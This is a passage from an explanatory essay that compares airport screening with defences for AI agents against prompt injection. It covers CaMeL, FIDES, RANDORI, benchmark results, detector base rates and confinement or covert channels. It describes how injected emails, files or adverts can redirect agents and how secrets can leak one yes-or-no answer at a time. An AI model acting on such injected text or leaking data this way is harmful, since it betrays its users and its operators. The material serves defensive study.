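An interpreter, ordinary software outside both models, then runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the email and records its source as untrusted. It then passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in the form of an email address. The interpreter records that this address derives from the email, so the address is also untrusted.

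Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the sending tool's policy, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already list the address as trusted, the interpreter sends the reminder. If not, it can ask her to approve the address.

Now suppose the email contains a prompt injection. If it is an instruction to delete her files, nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes files and the quarantined model couldn't run one. If it gives an attacker's address as Bob's, the quarantined model may well return that address. CaMeL's policy check catches this, but Willison's original design would have sent the reminder to the attacker, a flaw he credits the DeepMind researchers with finding.

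*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls these two protections control flow integrity and data flow security. Control flow integrity means that untrusted text can't change which actions the program contains or the conditions for taking them. Data flow security means that untrusted text can't corrupt the details of those actions, such as the address. Planning before reading provides only control flow integrity, so CaMeL needs labels and policies for data flow security.

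### FIDES plans one step at a time

A complete plan works well when a request determines the steps. The shop's standing instruction to deal with customers' email doesn't determine them, because the right response to a stranger's email might be a refund, an apology or a search for a lost parcel. A planner could write a branch for each of these, but the plan wouldn't cover situations the planner failed to anticipate.

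FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses one action per turn based on the results so far. It hides a result from the planning model only if the result's label is more restrictive than the label of the text already in the model's context. FIDES stores the hidden text in a variable, and the planner receives only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, much as a baggage handler can load a sealed suitcase without opening it. Trusted dates and amounts stay visible, so the planner can use them in its decisions.

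Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the hidden text. In one of the researchers' examples, an assistant reads three emails and must create a calendar event if any of them contains a meeting request. The planner has a quarantined model check for one and sees only its yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool unread.

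A yes-or-no answer taken from untrusted email is only one bit, which is too small to hold an instruction. FIDES can include the type of data in its label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block an untrusted sentence. The researchers left this feature out of their benchmark tests, so the results do not show how well it works.

The shop could handle the vase in the same way. The order number would come from the claim form in the customer's account and the price from the database, and the shop can label both as trusted. It would use the customer's message only to determine whether it reports a breakage. A stranger could then influence whether the shop pays €30, but not how much it pays or to whom. This gives much the same protection as a credential tied to one case.

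### What the checks cost

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent performs office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data it reads. In May 2025, Costa and colleagues reported results on its 97 tasks with GPT-4o. Excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent with no policy checks, and 21 against FIDES with its checks off. With checks on, no attack succeeded against either. The label checks therefore stopped these attacks even without hidden variables, which mainly helped the agent complete more of the users' work.

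| Setting | Basic agent without checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Workplace chat | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack. Averaged over the four settings, the checks cut the basic agent's score from 84 to 42 per cent, and FIDES raised it to 50. Travel was an exception. The checks did not lower the basic agent's score there, because many travel tools may run on untrusted text as long as no private data leaks. GPT-4o also struggled with FIDES's variables in that setting.

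A better model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16. Models have improved a lot since, so the 2025 figures probably overstate the loss from muddled variables. But some failures were by design, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid.

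*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) quotes a completion rate of 67 per cent for CaMeL across AgentDojo. Tallam and Miller did not measure this figure themselves, and they work for a start-up that proposes additions to the design. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. With the policy checks off, it completed 67 per cent of attempts with one model and 71 per cent with the other. With the checks on, it completed 37.5 per cent with both, and no attack succeeded.

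Those runs covered only 16 tasks, three times each, and the margin of error on the 37.5 per cent is about 27 points. The researchers were also comparing CaMeL with their own system. Still, they cite a similar drop in a different design, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks but only 8 when its developers turned on the policies. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Strict policies seem to prevent such agents from completing nearly half of the tasks they otherwise could, at least in banking and workplace chat.

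*ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, because the programs it writes are longer than an ordinary tool request.

### Getting the lost tasks back

Several designs from 2026 try to recover the lost work. Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI, which completed 36 of 48 banking attempts with its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL completed with the same model. RANDORI first tests its program in a simulated environment, where it can make mistakes and try again without letting untrusted text into the planning. It runs the program on real data only after this testing.

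RANDORI can also endorse particular values, which means relabelling untrusted data as trusted. Each endorsement is an explicit statement in the program, so a reviewer can find every one. Some of the recovered tasks depended on endorsement. Without it, completed attempts fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

The researchers had also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, CaMeL labels only the steps that run, so it can miss a secret that a program reveals by skipping a step. They responded with a programming language for agents and a computer-checked proof that secret data can't affect the public outputs of any program written in it. The one exception is that an observer may learn something from whether the program finishes. The proof still holds when a program endorses untrusted data, because endorsement changes only the integrity part of a label.

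FIDES, too, tracks where data goes but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because a rule against all such inferences would in effect forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading secret data.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, another paper from 2026, presents PRUDENTIA, a planner that takes the policies into account from the start. Earlier planners accounted for a policy only after it blocked an action. The paper reports that PRUDENTIA completed more tasks and relied less on human oversight than earlier designs that enforced the same policies.

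Foerster and colleagues extended CaMeL to agents that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent can't see the screen while it plans, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and it kept up to 57 per cent of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction. The researchers had to leave out CaMeL's data policies, because the same click may log a user in or delete a file depending on what is under the cursor. A policy for the shop's refund tool is easier to write because the tool does only one thing.

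FIDES is also available to ordinary developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, now includes FIDES as an experimental feature.

### Labels spread, and someone has to write them

Labels tend to spread until an agent can do very little. Microsoft lists this among the limits of its release, noting that once an agent has read something untrusted, the rest of its run counts as untrusted unless a developer removes that text. A support agent would be unable to pay a refund after opening its first email. Airports avoid this problem because they can screen a passenger, who then counts as clean.

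Hidden variables, yes-or-no answers and a fresh session for each customer all slow the spread, but the first two do so by hiding content from the planner, which makes the agent worse at handling unusual messages. Suppose a customer writes that the vase arrived intact but was a present for somebody who has since died, and asks whether she can return it. If the agent receives only a "no" to the question "does this report a breakage?", it may send her a cheerful reply about caring for ceramics. The shop would need an "other" category whose messages go to a person.

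Users also have to write and maintain the security policies, as the CaMeL researchers acknowledge in a passage Willison quotes. Willison adds that after two decades in application security he still has trouble thinking such policies through. Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest shared rule modules, and stricter checks for irreversible actions than for reading a calendar. An organisation with four tools could probably write sensible policies in an afternoon.

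For a small shop, a forgotten label is the greater danger. In Microsoft's release, data from a tool without a label counts as trusted and public. Airports generally do the opposite with both cargo and arriving passengers. An airline can't load a box just because nobody has recorded anything suspicious about it. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled sources should count as untrusted instead, and the shop should want that. A forgotten label would then block legitimate refunds, but someone would notice within a day, whereas a leak might go unnoticed for months.

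Labels also protect data only in software that reads them. If the analyst pastes customers' addresses into a spreadsheet without labels, the pasted addresses have no restrictions.

### Lies that break no rule

Even with complete labels and sensible policies, harmful text can mislead an agent into choosing badly among permitted actions. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could persuade the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which FIDES would then deliver to the user. Foerster and colleagues found that a deceptive advertisement could steer their agent to an attacker's website along a branch its plan allowed.

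RANDORI resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had asked it to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had changed the file. CaMeL's developers had seen an attack on the same task succeed in their own tests and classed it as outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent. Labels could stop such an attack only by blocking every payment based on a file, including legitimate ones.

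The score of 1,294 out of 1,296 also makes the labels look better than they are. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. Planning before reading generally defeats those attacks without any labels.

Supporters can reply that they never promised to detect lies, only to limit the damage a lie can do. This is a good answer for the refund desk, where a lie can cost the shop no more than the price of the order. A bank or a travel agent could set similar limits on many routine actions.

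Tracking helps less with the deployment tool. The error logs contain visitors' text, so any code the agent writes after reading them is untrusted, and a sensible policy would not let it go live without approval. The agent can't reduce a new checkout page to a yes or no. Unless something can read the new code and judge whether it is safe, the shop still has a broken page and nobody on the website team awake, as it did with the firm boundary.

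## Can a check recognise what is dangerous?

A person, scanner or second AI model that reads the agent's new code at night will help the shop only if it can tell a harmful change from a harmless one. The five views depend on that ability to different degrees. A firm boundary protects roughly as much as its check detects, because anything the check misses can move about inside. Zero trust adds more checks, which help only if they don't all miss the same things. Information-flow control needs the least recognition, since software can act on a label without judging the text. Those who think organisations make the boundary would expect detection to vary with the shift and its habits as well as the scanner. Engineers who separate what changes from what stays would expect to replace the detector often.

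### What undercover testers carried through

Official tests at American airports offer some evidence of how well checks detect danger. Investigators pose as passengers and try to carry mock weapons or simulated explosives through a checkpoint. In 2015 screeners reportedly failed 67 of 70 such tests, or 96 per cent (The Washington Times, 2015). The testers worked for John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department. They were ordinary auditors, which weakened the department's explanation of the result.

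That September, The Washington Times reported that Roth's office had tested eight airports and blamed the failures on the technology, human error and the TSA's own procedures. Roth spoke of "layers of security simply missing". Such a failure rate therefore reflects the whole checkpoint, and a better scanner would not lower it much if the surrounding procedures were at fault.

Most of the published failure rates come from leaks, because the TSA classifies the validated results as secret. Roth (2015) told Congress that this was justified, and that the secrecy also covers any analysis of trends. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, one speaker recalled a 2007 leak that put the failure rate at 75 per cent. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reported failures more than half the time in another round of tests in 2017. When ABC News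 asked its source whether the rate was 80 per cent, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." CBS News put it above 70 per cent, according to FOX 11's *TSA agents routinely fail security tests, federal probe finds*.

These figures can't show whether screening got better or worse, because the tests may not have been equally hard. Auditors presumably look for weak points, so a 96 per cent failure rate doesn't mean that 96 of every 100 forgotten penknives reach the gate. The leaks also leave out how many harmless bags the screeners stopped, which matters because a checkpoint could achieve a perfect detection rate by stopping every bag.

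The latest known audit produced no public failure rate. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (2026) describes an inspector general's report, issued on 1 November 2025, that identified serious vulnerabilities at checkpoints nationwide. Investigators questioned whether the scanners could support a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, so the people who ran the checkpoints couldn't respond to it. The department and the TSA call the report misleading and say they have taken all the recommended steps. They cite more than 1,000 tests of their own, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. But CBS News reports that as of March 2026 the inspector general had received no evidence of those steps.

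The TSA had also been slow to fix known weaknesses in the past. GAO auditors watched covert tests at five airports and reported in April 2019 that the TSA's new process for handling the results had not yet resolved any vulnerabilities. Officials sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office should start the work (GAO, 2019).

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Screeners may miss weapons partly because they hardly ever see one. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers look for targets in pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe's group proposed that people give up each search sooner when they keep correctly answering "nothing there". In 2013 Wolfe and other colleagues found that newly trained American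 airport screeners also missed more threats when threats were rare.

Fleck and Mitroff offer another explanation of the 2005 result in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They suspected that people often notice the target, but only after pressing the wrong key. Twenty young adults searched for a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and half could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

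| Share of pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction allowed | Tools missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

About two-thirds of the misses in the rarest condition therefore look like slips of the hand. An airport could deal with these cheaply by letting screeners rewind the belt. The evidence is thin, though. Each group had ten people, and each person saw only 20 tools in the rarest condition. Fleck and Mitroff call the link to baggage screening tenuous, and they mention another experiment, by Wolfe's group, in which the miss rate stayed fairly high despite penalties for answering too fast.

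Mitroff later studied much rarer targets, using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect luggage. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* covers millions of searches. Players found 92 per cent of the targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Even if two-thirds of the misses in the rarest group were slips, players would have overlooked about a quarter of the targets in that group.

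Working in security may not protect people from the effect, even though a screener has more at stake than someone playing a game on the bus. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of identity checks, found that security professionals also failed to spot fake identity cards when fakes were rare.

### False threats on real bags

Many airports try to counter the problem by showing screeners threats more often. In threat image projection, the X-ray system adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to report it, and then learns whether she was right. This feedback is possible because the right answer is already recorded, which it isn't for ordinary bags.

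*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports under European Union rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88 per cent of the projected threats. The gap between that result and the 67 failures in 70 undercover tests would be hard to explain by the difference in country alone, but the tests also measure different things. A projected image tests one person looking at one screen, while an undercover tester tests the equipment, procedures and staff together and has planned how to get past them.

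The projected threats may also be too easy to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. They judged that about a third had a visual flaw, such as an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for those projected onto bags. Some of the 88 per cent may therefore reflect skill at spotting projections.

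Feedback may also help less than airports hope. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, people still missed rare fakes when told whether each answer was right. If baggage screeners are similar, the projections help mainly by raising the number of threats screeners see, and they may help less with threats outside the image library.

### A listed object and a sentence

A baggage screener at least has a list of prohibited items. A gun is dangerous whoever packed it, so regulators can name it in advance. Some objects are harder to classify, like the steel cable that one official let a passenger keep, but the official could examine it and ask what it was for.

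Whether a sentence is dangerous depends on who wrote it and what its reader can do. "Please send the parcel to my sister's address instead" is an ordinary request from the buyer but an attempted theft from anyone else. The shop can't solve this by looking for instructions in its email, because customers write to a support desk to ask it to do things, and a filter that blocked every message containing an instruction would block most of the inbox.

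Software engineers did solve a problem that looks very similar. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose the shop's website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into the search box. If she types a fragment of SQL, the database may execute it and let her read or change every record. Developers prevent this attack, called SQL injection, with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats her text only as something to search for, even if it looks like a command, so nobody has to recognise an attack.

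David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that this cure has no equivalent for language models. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it. Training a model to prioritise its instructions and marking the data both make attacks harder, but they add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none.

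For this reason David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a harder case than Hardy's compiler, whose fault an engineer could fix. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fix SQL injection. Blocking known bad phrases won't prevent the attacks, because an attacker can always reword them, and buyers should distrust any product whose makers say it can "stop" them. Researchers have defeated many published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, so a detector's score on last year's attacks probably overstates how well it would handle new ones.

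The argument shows that a model can't guarantee the separation, but not how often it will fail. People also hear orders and gossip through the same ears, and they usually tell them apart. A later model might be fooled very rarely, and whether that is good enough depends on how many messages it reads and how often one attacker can try.

### Ten hostile emails in a million

Suppose an email provider screens a million messages, 10 of them hostile. Its detector catches 95 per cent of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. The rates are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

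- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, so 9 or 10.
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01, or about 10,000.

The probability that an alarm is true is 9.5 ÷ 10,009.5, or less than one in a thousand. Reviewing all the alarms at three minutes each would take about 500 hours. Raising the detection rate to 99 per cent would hardly help, since it would catch on average less than half an additional hostile message. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would help much more, because only about 100 false alarms would remain and roughly one alarm in twelve would be true.

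The online shop receives a hundred emails a day, so the original detector would raise about one false alarm a day. At the same rate of attack, the shop would receive a hostile email about once every three years. One alarm a day is easy to check, but whoever checks them would have the same problem as an airport screener, because she would open about a thousand harmless emails for every hostile one. Her targets would be rarer than those that Airport Scanner players found 27 per cent of the time. If she did no better than the players, she and the detector together would catch only about a quarter of hostile emails (0.95 × 0.27 ≈ 0.26). She would probably do better, since she has minutes to look at each email and a player has only seconds. The shop could also copy airports by planting one fake attack a week among her alarms, so that about one in eight was worth finding, although she might learn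 to recognise the fakes.

Airports also have false alarms, but an officer can usually resolve one by opening the bag and looking for a gun. Rereading an email about a broken vase is much less conclusive.

### Fourteen tries

The same detector gives less protection against someone who can keep trying. If it catches each attempt with probability 0.95, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. For 14 attempts, that is about 51 per cent.

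| Share of attempts caught | Attempts needed for an even chance that one gets through |
|---|---|
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

A passenger caught with a gun rarely gets a second attempt, because she is in front of staff with a boarding card in her hand and the police may arrest her. Another attempt would require another ticket and someone willing to risk prison, and staff would be on guard after the first arrest. A checkpoint that caught only half of its attackers could therefore still deter most of them. This deterrence adds to the value of an airport's check, provided that would-be attackers don't believe the detection rate is close to zero. That is a reasonable argument for keeping test results from the public, but not from the TSA.

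An email costs almost nothing to send. The sender may live in another country and use an address created that morning, and no one is detained when a message is blocked. A program can make even 693 attempts in an afternoon.

Real attempts aren't independent. If a sender repeats a blocked message, the shop will probably block it again, but a sender who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 14 attempts. David C expects attackers to have to refine their messages, so he advises operators to log failed tool calls and respond to them as early signs of an attack. For example, if its payment system refused three odd refund requests in an hour, the shop could pass all claims to its staff for the rest of the day. That would restore a little of the airport's advantage, but it wouldn't help against a sender who had practised elsewhere on the same detector.

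Accidents are easier to deal with than attacks because nobody is deliberately exploiting the gaps in the check. Suppose that the agent writes 50 repairs a year at night, that one in a hundred is harmful by mistake, and that a second model catches 95 per cent of harmful code. A harmful repair would then reach the website about once in 40 years, as long as the two models don't share blind spots. Suppose instead that somebody types hostile text into the shop's web forms every night for two weeks and the agent writes harmful code each time. The second model would then have about an even chance of missing at least one harmful change.

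### Checks that don't have to recognise danger

Some checks avoid having to recognise what is dangerous by defining what may pass and refusing everything else. For years, for example, airports limited most containers of liquid in cabin bags to 100 millilitres, so the screener didn't have to work out what was in a bottle of shampoo.

The shop already has several checks of both kinds.

| Check | How it decides | Effect of repeated attempts | What can still get through |
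|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | The field holds an order number and nothing else | None | A genuine number for the wrong order |
| Allowlist | The destination, or the version of the website, is on a short list | None | Misuse of something on the list |
| Limit on amounts | The refund and the day's total are below set figures | None | Lies that stay below the limit |
| Injection detector | The text resembles an attack | The chance of a miss grows | Attacks unlike those in its training |
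| Review of new code by a person or a model | The code looks harmful | The chance of a miss grows | Harm that looks like a repair |

The first three checks are dependable because the wording of an email has no effect on them. The credential tied to a case will block the fourteenth request on somebody else's order just as it blocked the first. But each is dependable only in enforcing its own rule. Software has to apply the rule correctly every time, and the rule itself may permit something harmful, as Anthropic found when files left through a destination on its own allowlist. The last two checks are only probabilistic, but they are worth having where a miss costs little, as with a €30 refund, and where the danger is an honest mistake.

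David C emphasises the first kind most, and names CaMeL as one of the first major designs to limit prompt injection this way. As in Microsoft's reasoning, an attacker may be able to do anything the model's tools allow. If the remaining risk is more than the system can tolerate, the job may not suit a language model.

He also passes on a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading something from a party should have no more privileges than that party. A customer may claim a refund on her own order, so an agent that has read her email may request one. A visitor filling in a web form has no right to change the website, so the rule, like the labels, would stop the agent from deploying new code after reading the form. Applied strictly, it would also stop the agent from restoring an approved version at night, though the shop could reasonably make an exception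 for that.

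## Do data behave like passengers after crossing?

Some hostile emails will get past any check, so the shop also has to know what an email can do once it is inside, and whether anyone can get it out again. Airports have an advantage here because a person can't be in two places at once. At any moment,

people inside = people who have entered − people who have left.

If 4,000 people have entered a departure lounge since it opened and 3,100 have left, 900 are still there. Guards who empty the lounge and watch its doors know that it stays empty.

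This equation doesn't hold for data. When the support agent copies an address from the customer database into a reply, the address also stays in the database, so a thief can copy every record without removing any. Ordinary software also makes backups, search indexes and summaries, so copies multiply even when nothing crosses a boundary. Two records can merge into one sentence. The shop therefore can't work out how many copies exist, or where they are, by counting what crossed.

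This difference causes the most trouble for the firm boundary, because its methods for cleaning up after a failure assume that whatever got in is still somewhere inside. Supporters of information-flow control expect data to spread, so they attach labels to it.

### Clearing a terminal

Airports treat anything an unchecked person could have touched as suspect until somebody has looked at it. If unauthorised people may have been in a security restricted area, the European Commission requires the airport to search the parts that could have been contaminated. The search must happen as soon as possible, even without proof that anyone left anything behind. In critical parts, the duty also covers passengers arriving from European Union airports that use alternative security measures, unless someone meets them and escorts them out. The European Commission did not change this duty when it amended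 the rules in February 2026.

Searching the building can find objects an intruder may have hidden, but not something she may have handed to another passenger, so the people need checking too. In the United States, the TSA's policy is to evacuate the terminal and screen everyone again, which happens several times a year, according to Axios' *TSA protocols create security risks, experts say*.

At about 12:25 p.m. on 18 August 2022, a traveller at San Diego airport walked into the sterile area of Terminal 2 with a carry-on bag that screeners had picked out for a further check. Officers couldn't find him, so they evacuated both halves of the terminal, including aircraft that had already boarded. The Los Angeles Times' *Man breaches security at San Diego airport; terminal evacuated as officials search* (2022) reported that dogs and their handlers swept the building while departing flights waited.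 According to CBS 8, the TSA expected to rescreen between 5,000 and 7,000 people and began at about 2:35 p.m., though KPBS (2022) put the start shortly after 3 p.m. By either account, departures had stopped for more than two hours before rescreening began.

In 2026, two airports made passengers who had already cleared security leave after one person breached it. On 15 April, a passenger entered a restricted area of Auckland's domestic terminal without screening, and hundreds of people had to leave and go through security again. Newstalk ZB's *Passenger in a restricted area who evaded screening sparks airport security breach* (2026) reported a 55-minute wait at the checkpoint. At Hamburg on 12 June, a man entered the security area without permission at about 9:45 a.m. Eason's *Hamburg Airport evacuated following security incident* (2026) reported that everyone who had passed security had to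 leave, even people already in their seats, and that the evacuation lasted two hours. The airport expected delays and cancellations for the rest of the day, according to The Straits Times' *Delays, cancellations at Hamburg airport after security-related evacuation* (2026).

German police thought the man had probably lost his way, and officials in Auckland saw no sign of malice. They cleared the terminals anyway, because they could not rule out that someone had passed an item to another person. Clearing a terminal is expensive, but it works in principle, because once staff have emptied the building, searched it and screened everyone who re-enters, it is about as secure as it was before the breach.

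### One checkpoint for a large zone

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, thinks such clearances expose a flaw in the design. *Airport Security Breach* (Schneier, 2007) calls the checkpoint system a single point of failure, because one person who slips through makes everybody past it suspect. He was writing about a breach at Charlotte, North Carolina, where 15 aircraft took off before anyone could stop them. The TSA had the passengers screened when they landed. American passengers can usually change planes without another check, so in effect all the country's airports share one screened zone, and a failure in Charlotte could make everybody in another state's departure lounge suspect.

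Some failures are bound to happen, so Schneier wants systems that "fail gracefully", meaning that one mistake shouldn't shut down a whole terminal. *Airport Security Failure* (Schneier, 2006) describes a man at LaGuardia who walked off before screeners could check his shoes, and between 2,500 and 3,000 people had to go through security again.

Smaller zones are the obvious remedy. Schneier (2010), in *Breaching the Secure Area in Airports*, describes Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which screened passengers at the gate, so a breach affected only the people at that gate. His readers pointed out that only some flights were screened this way. Separate terminals have a similar effect. When a mistaken recorded announcement emptied Terminal E at Dallas Fort Worth, most of the airport operated as usual because it has four other terminals. Axios notes that the same mistake at Dallas Love Field, which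 has only one terminal, would have emptied the whole airport.

Suppose that 6,000 people are waiting behind one checkpoint, and a breach means rescreening all of them. If the airport splits them into five equal zones, each with its own checkpoint, a breach means rescreening only 1,200. But if each checkpoint fails as often as the old one did, the airport will have five times as many breaches and rescreen the same number of people over a year. Division always reduces the number of people rescreened after a single breach, but it lowers the annual total only if each checkpoint fails less often than the old one did.

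In 2010, Schneier doubted that American airports should rebuild. Breaches are rare and better layouts are expensive, so he thought it was probably smartest to put up with occasionally clearing a terminal. His conclusion doesn't apply to a shop's software, which is much cheaper to divide than a terminal.

### Seven differences

The table compares passengers with data after they cross the boundary. The comparisons are inferences, though several are based on research into agents.

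| Point | A passenger | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Is in one place at a time | Can cross and also stay behind |
| Recall | Guards can order her back or meet her flight | The recipient can keep a copy whatever the sender asks |
| Identity | Is the same person on both sides | Can change wording, language or format, or merge with other data |
| Speed | Takes minutes to reach a gate | Can reach another continent in under a second |
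| Volume | Enters one at a time | Can cross in bulk, in a single message |
| Return flow | Can go in without anything coming out | A request usually brings back a reply, and both carry information |
| Commands | May talk a guard into something | May act as an instruction to whatever reads it |

The speed at which data move and the amount that can move at once each make the other more dangerous. If the shop has 50,000 customers and each record takes 200 characters, the whole list is about 10 megabytes, small enough to attach to one email. San Diego's officers had time to hold the aircraft, but by the time the shop's staff notice a strange message, it has probably arrived.

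Recall fails for a different reason. The TSA could still screen the passengers from Charlotte because it knew where each aircraft would land, and nobody could get off on the way. The shop may know which address received its customer list, but it has no power over the recipient's computer. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes unusually tight controls on outgoing data. Each release is valid once, for one exact message and one recipient, but the system doesn't control what the recipient does after delivery.

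The European Commission allows a screened worker to leave a critical part of an airport briefly and return unscreened, provided authorised people have watched her throughout. An engineer can't watch a web page in the same way. When an AI agent requests a page, the request may carry private information out and the page may bring a prompt injection back, so the operator has to check both.

Labels are hardest to keep accurate when data change identity. The cautious label rules avoid the problem by assuming that every input affected every output, but this prevents a considerable amount of work. A more precise tracker would have to follow each fact through the model. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) argues that no tracker can do this, because the model transforms the data. It proposes tagging sensitive values on the way in, looking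 for them at the exit, and limiting how much can leave in forms that the monitor doesn't recognise. That limit is part of a line of research that is more than 50 years old.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist then at Xerox, asked how a customer could give private data to someone else's program without having to trust its owner. The customer wants the result but doesn't want the program to pass the data on. Making sure that it can't is the confinement problem. Lampson noted that a wrong result at least leaves the customer with evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves none.

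Even with files and messages blocked, the owner still has to receive a bill. The program could leak the customer's data by choosing an amount that stands for something in it. If a bill can be any amount from €0.00 to €10.23, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible bills, so each one can carry 10 bits, or the answers to 10 yes-or-no questions.

Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds. Storage leaks use something that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for using the program, are meant to carry information but can carry more than they should. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on how fast the computer runs for other users, were never meant to carry information.

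Under Lampson's rules, a confined program must not keep any information from one call to the next. Any program it calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts that second program. The customer must also determine what goes into the bill and the other channels. Lampson compared this last rule to a purchase order, in which the buyer works out the price from a published list and the seller can refuse the order. Where full confinement would take too many resources, he suggested limiting how much each channel can carry and accepting some leakage.

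Airports don't have this problem because they search passengers for objects and don't restrict what they remember. The support agent has to write to customers in its own words, and those messages can carry far more information than a bill. The agent also breaks Lampson's first rule if the shop gives it a memory.

### Noninterference and the 128 questions

The strictest standard for such leaks is called noninterference. *Wanilla* (2025), a paper on checking a kind of low-level program, defines it with labels. Two inputs i₁ and i₂ are ℓ-equal, written i₁ =ℓ i₂, if they agree on everything labelled ℓ or lower. A system S is noninterferent if, for every label ℓ,

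i₁ =ℓ i₂ ⟹ S(i₁) =ℓ S(i₂).

If the system runs twice with the same public inputs but different secrets, someone who sees only the public outputs must not be able to tell the two runs apart. The same test works for integrity. If only the untrusted inputs change, all trusted outputs must stay the same.

Suppose the shop could run the same morning twice, changing only the wording of a customer's email. If a refund appeared in only one run, the email interfered with the payment system. A support desk where no email ever affected a payment would pass this test, but it couldn't issue a refund in response to an email about a broken vase. Designers of agents therefore usually accept a weaker guarantee.

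A common compromise, which FIDES allows, is to let untrusted or secret data through only as a yes or a no. Costa and colleagues point out that such a small output is also less useful for leaking information. This is true of a single answer. But suppose a program can read a 128-bit key, a secret string of 128 ones and zeros, and an outsider can keep asking the program questions.

- Before any questions, there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.
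- "Is the first digit a one?" rules out half of them, whichever answer comes back.
- After *n* such questions about different digits, 2¹²⁸⁻ⁿ possible keys remain.
- After 128 questions, one remains.

Every answer has the approved format, but together the answers leak the whole key. At one answer per email, and with the shop receiving a hundred emails a day, this would take less than two days. The support agent can't read the shop's payment key, because an intermediary program holds it, but anything the agent can read could leak the same way, and a ten-digit phone number would take only 34 questions.

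The limit therefore has to apply to the running total. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) does this with a ledger that adds up how much each answer could reveal. It measures leakage in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a secret six-digit code, a limit of 4 nats caps the chance of a correct guess at 34 per cent. Capping it at one in a thousand requires a limit of 0.006 nats, less than a hundredth of a bit. The paper acknowledges that under strong protection, an answer can barely use the secret at all.

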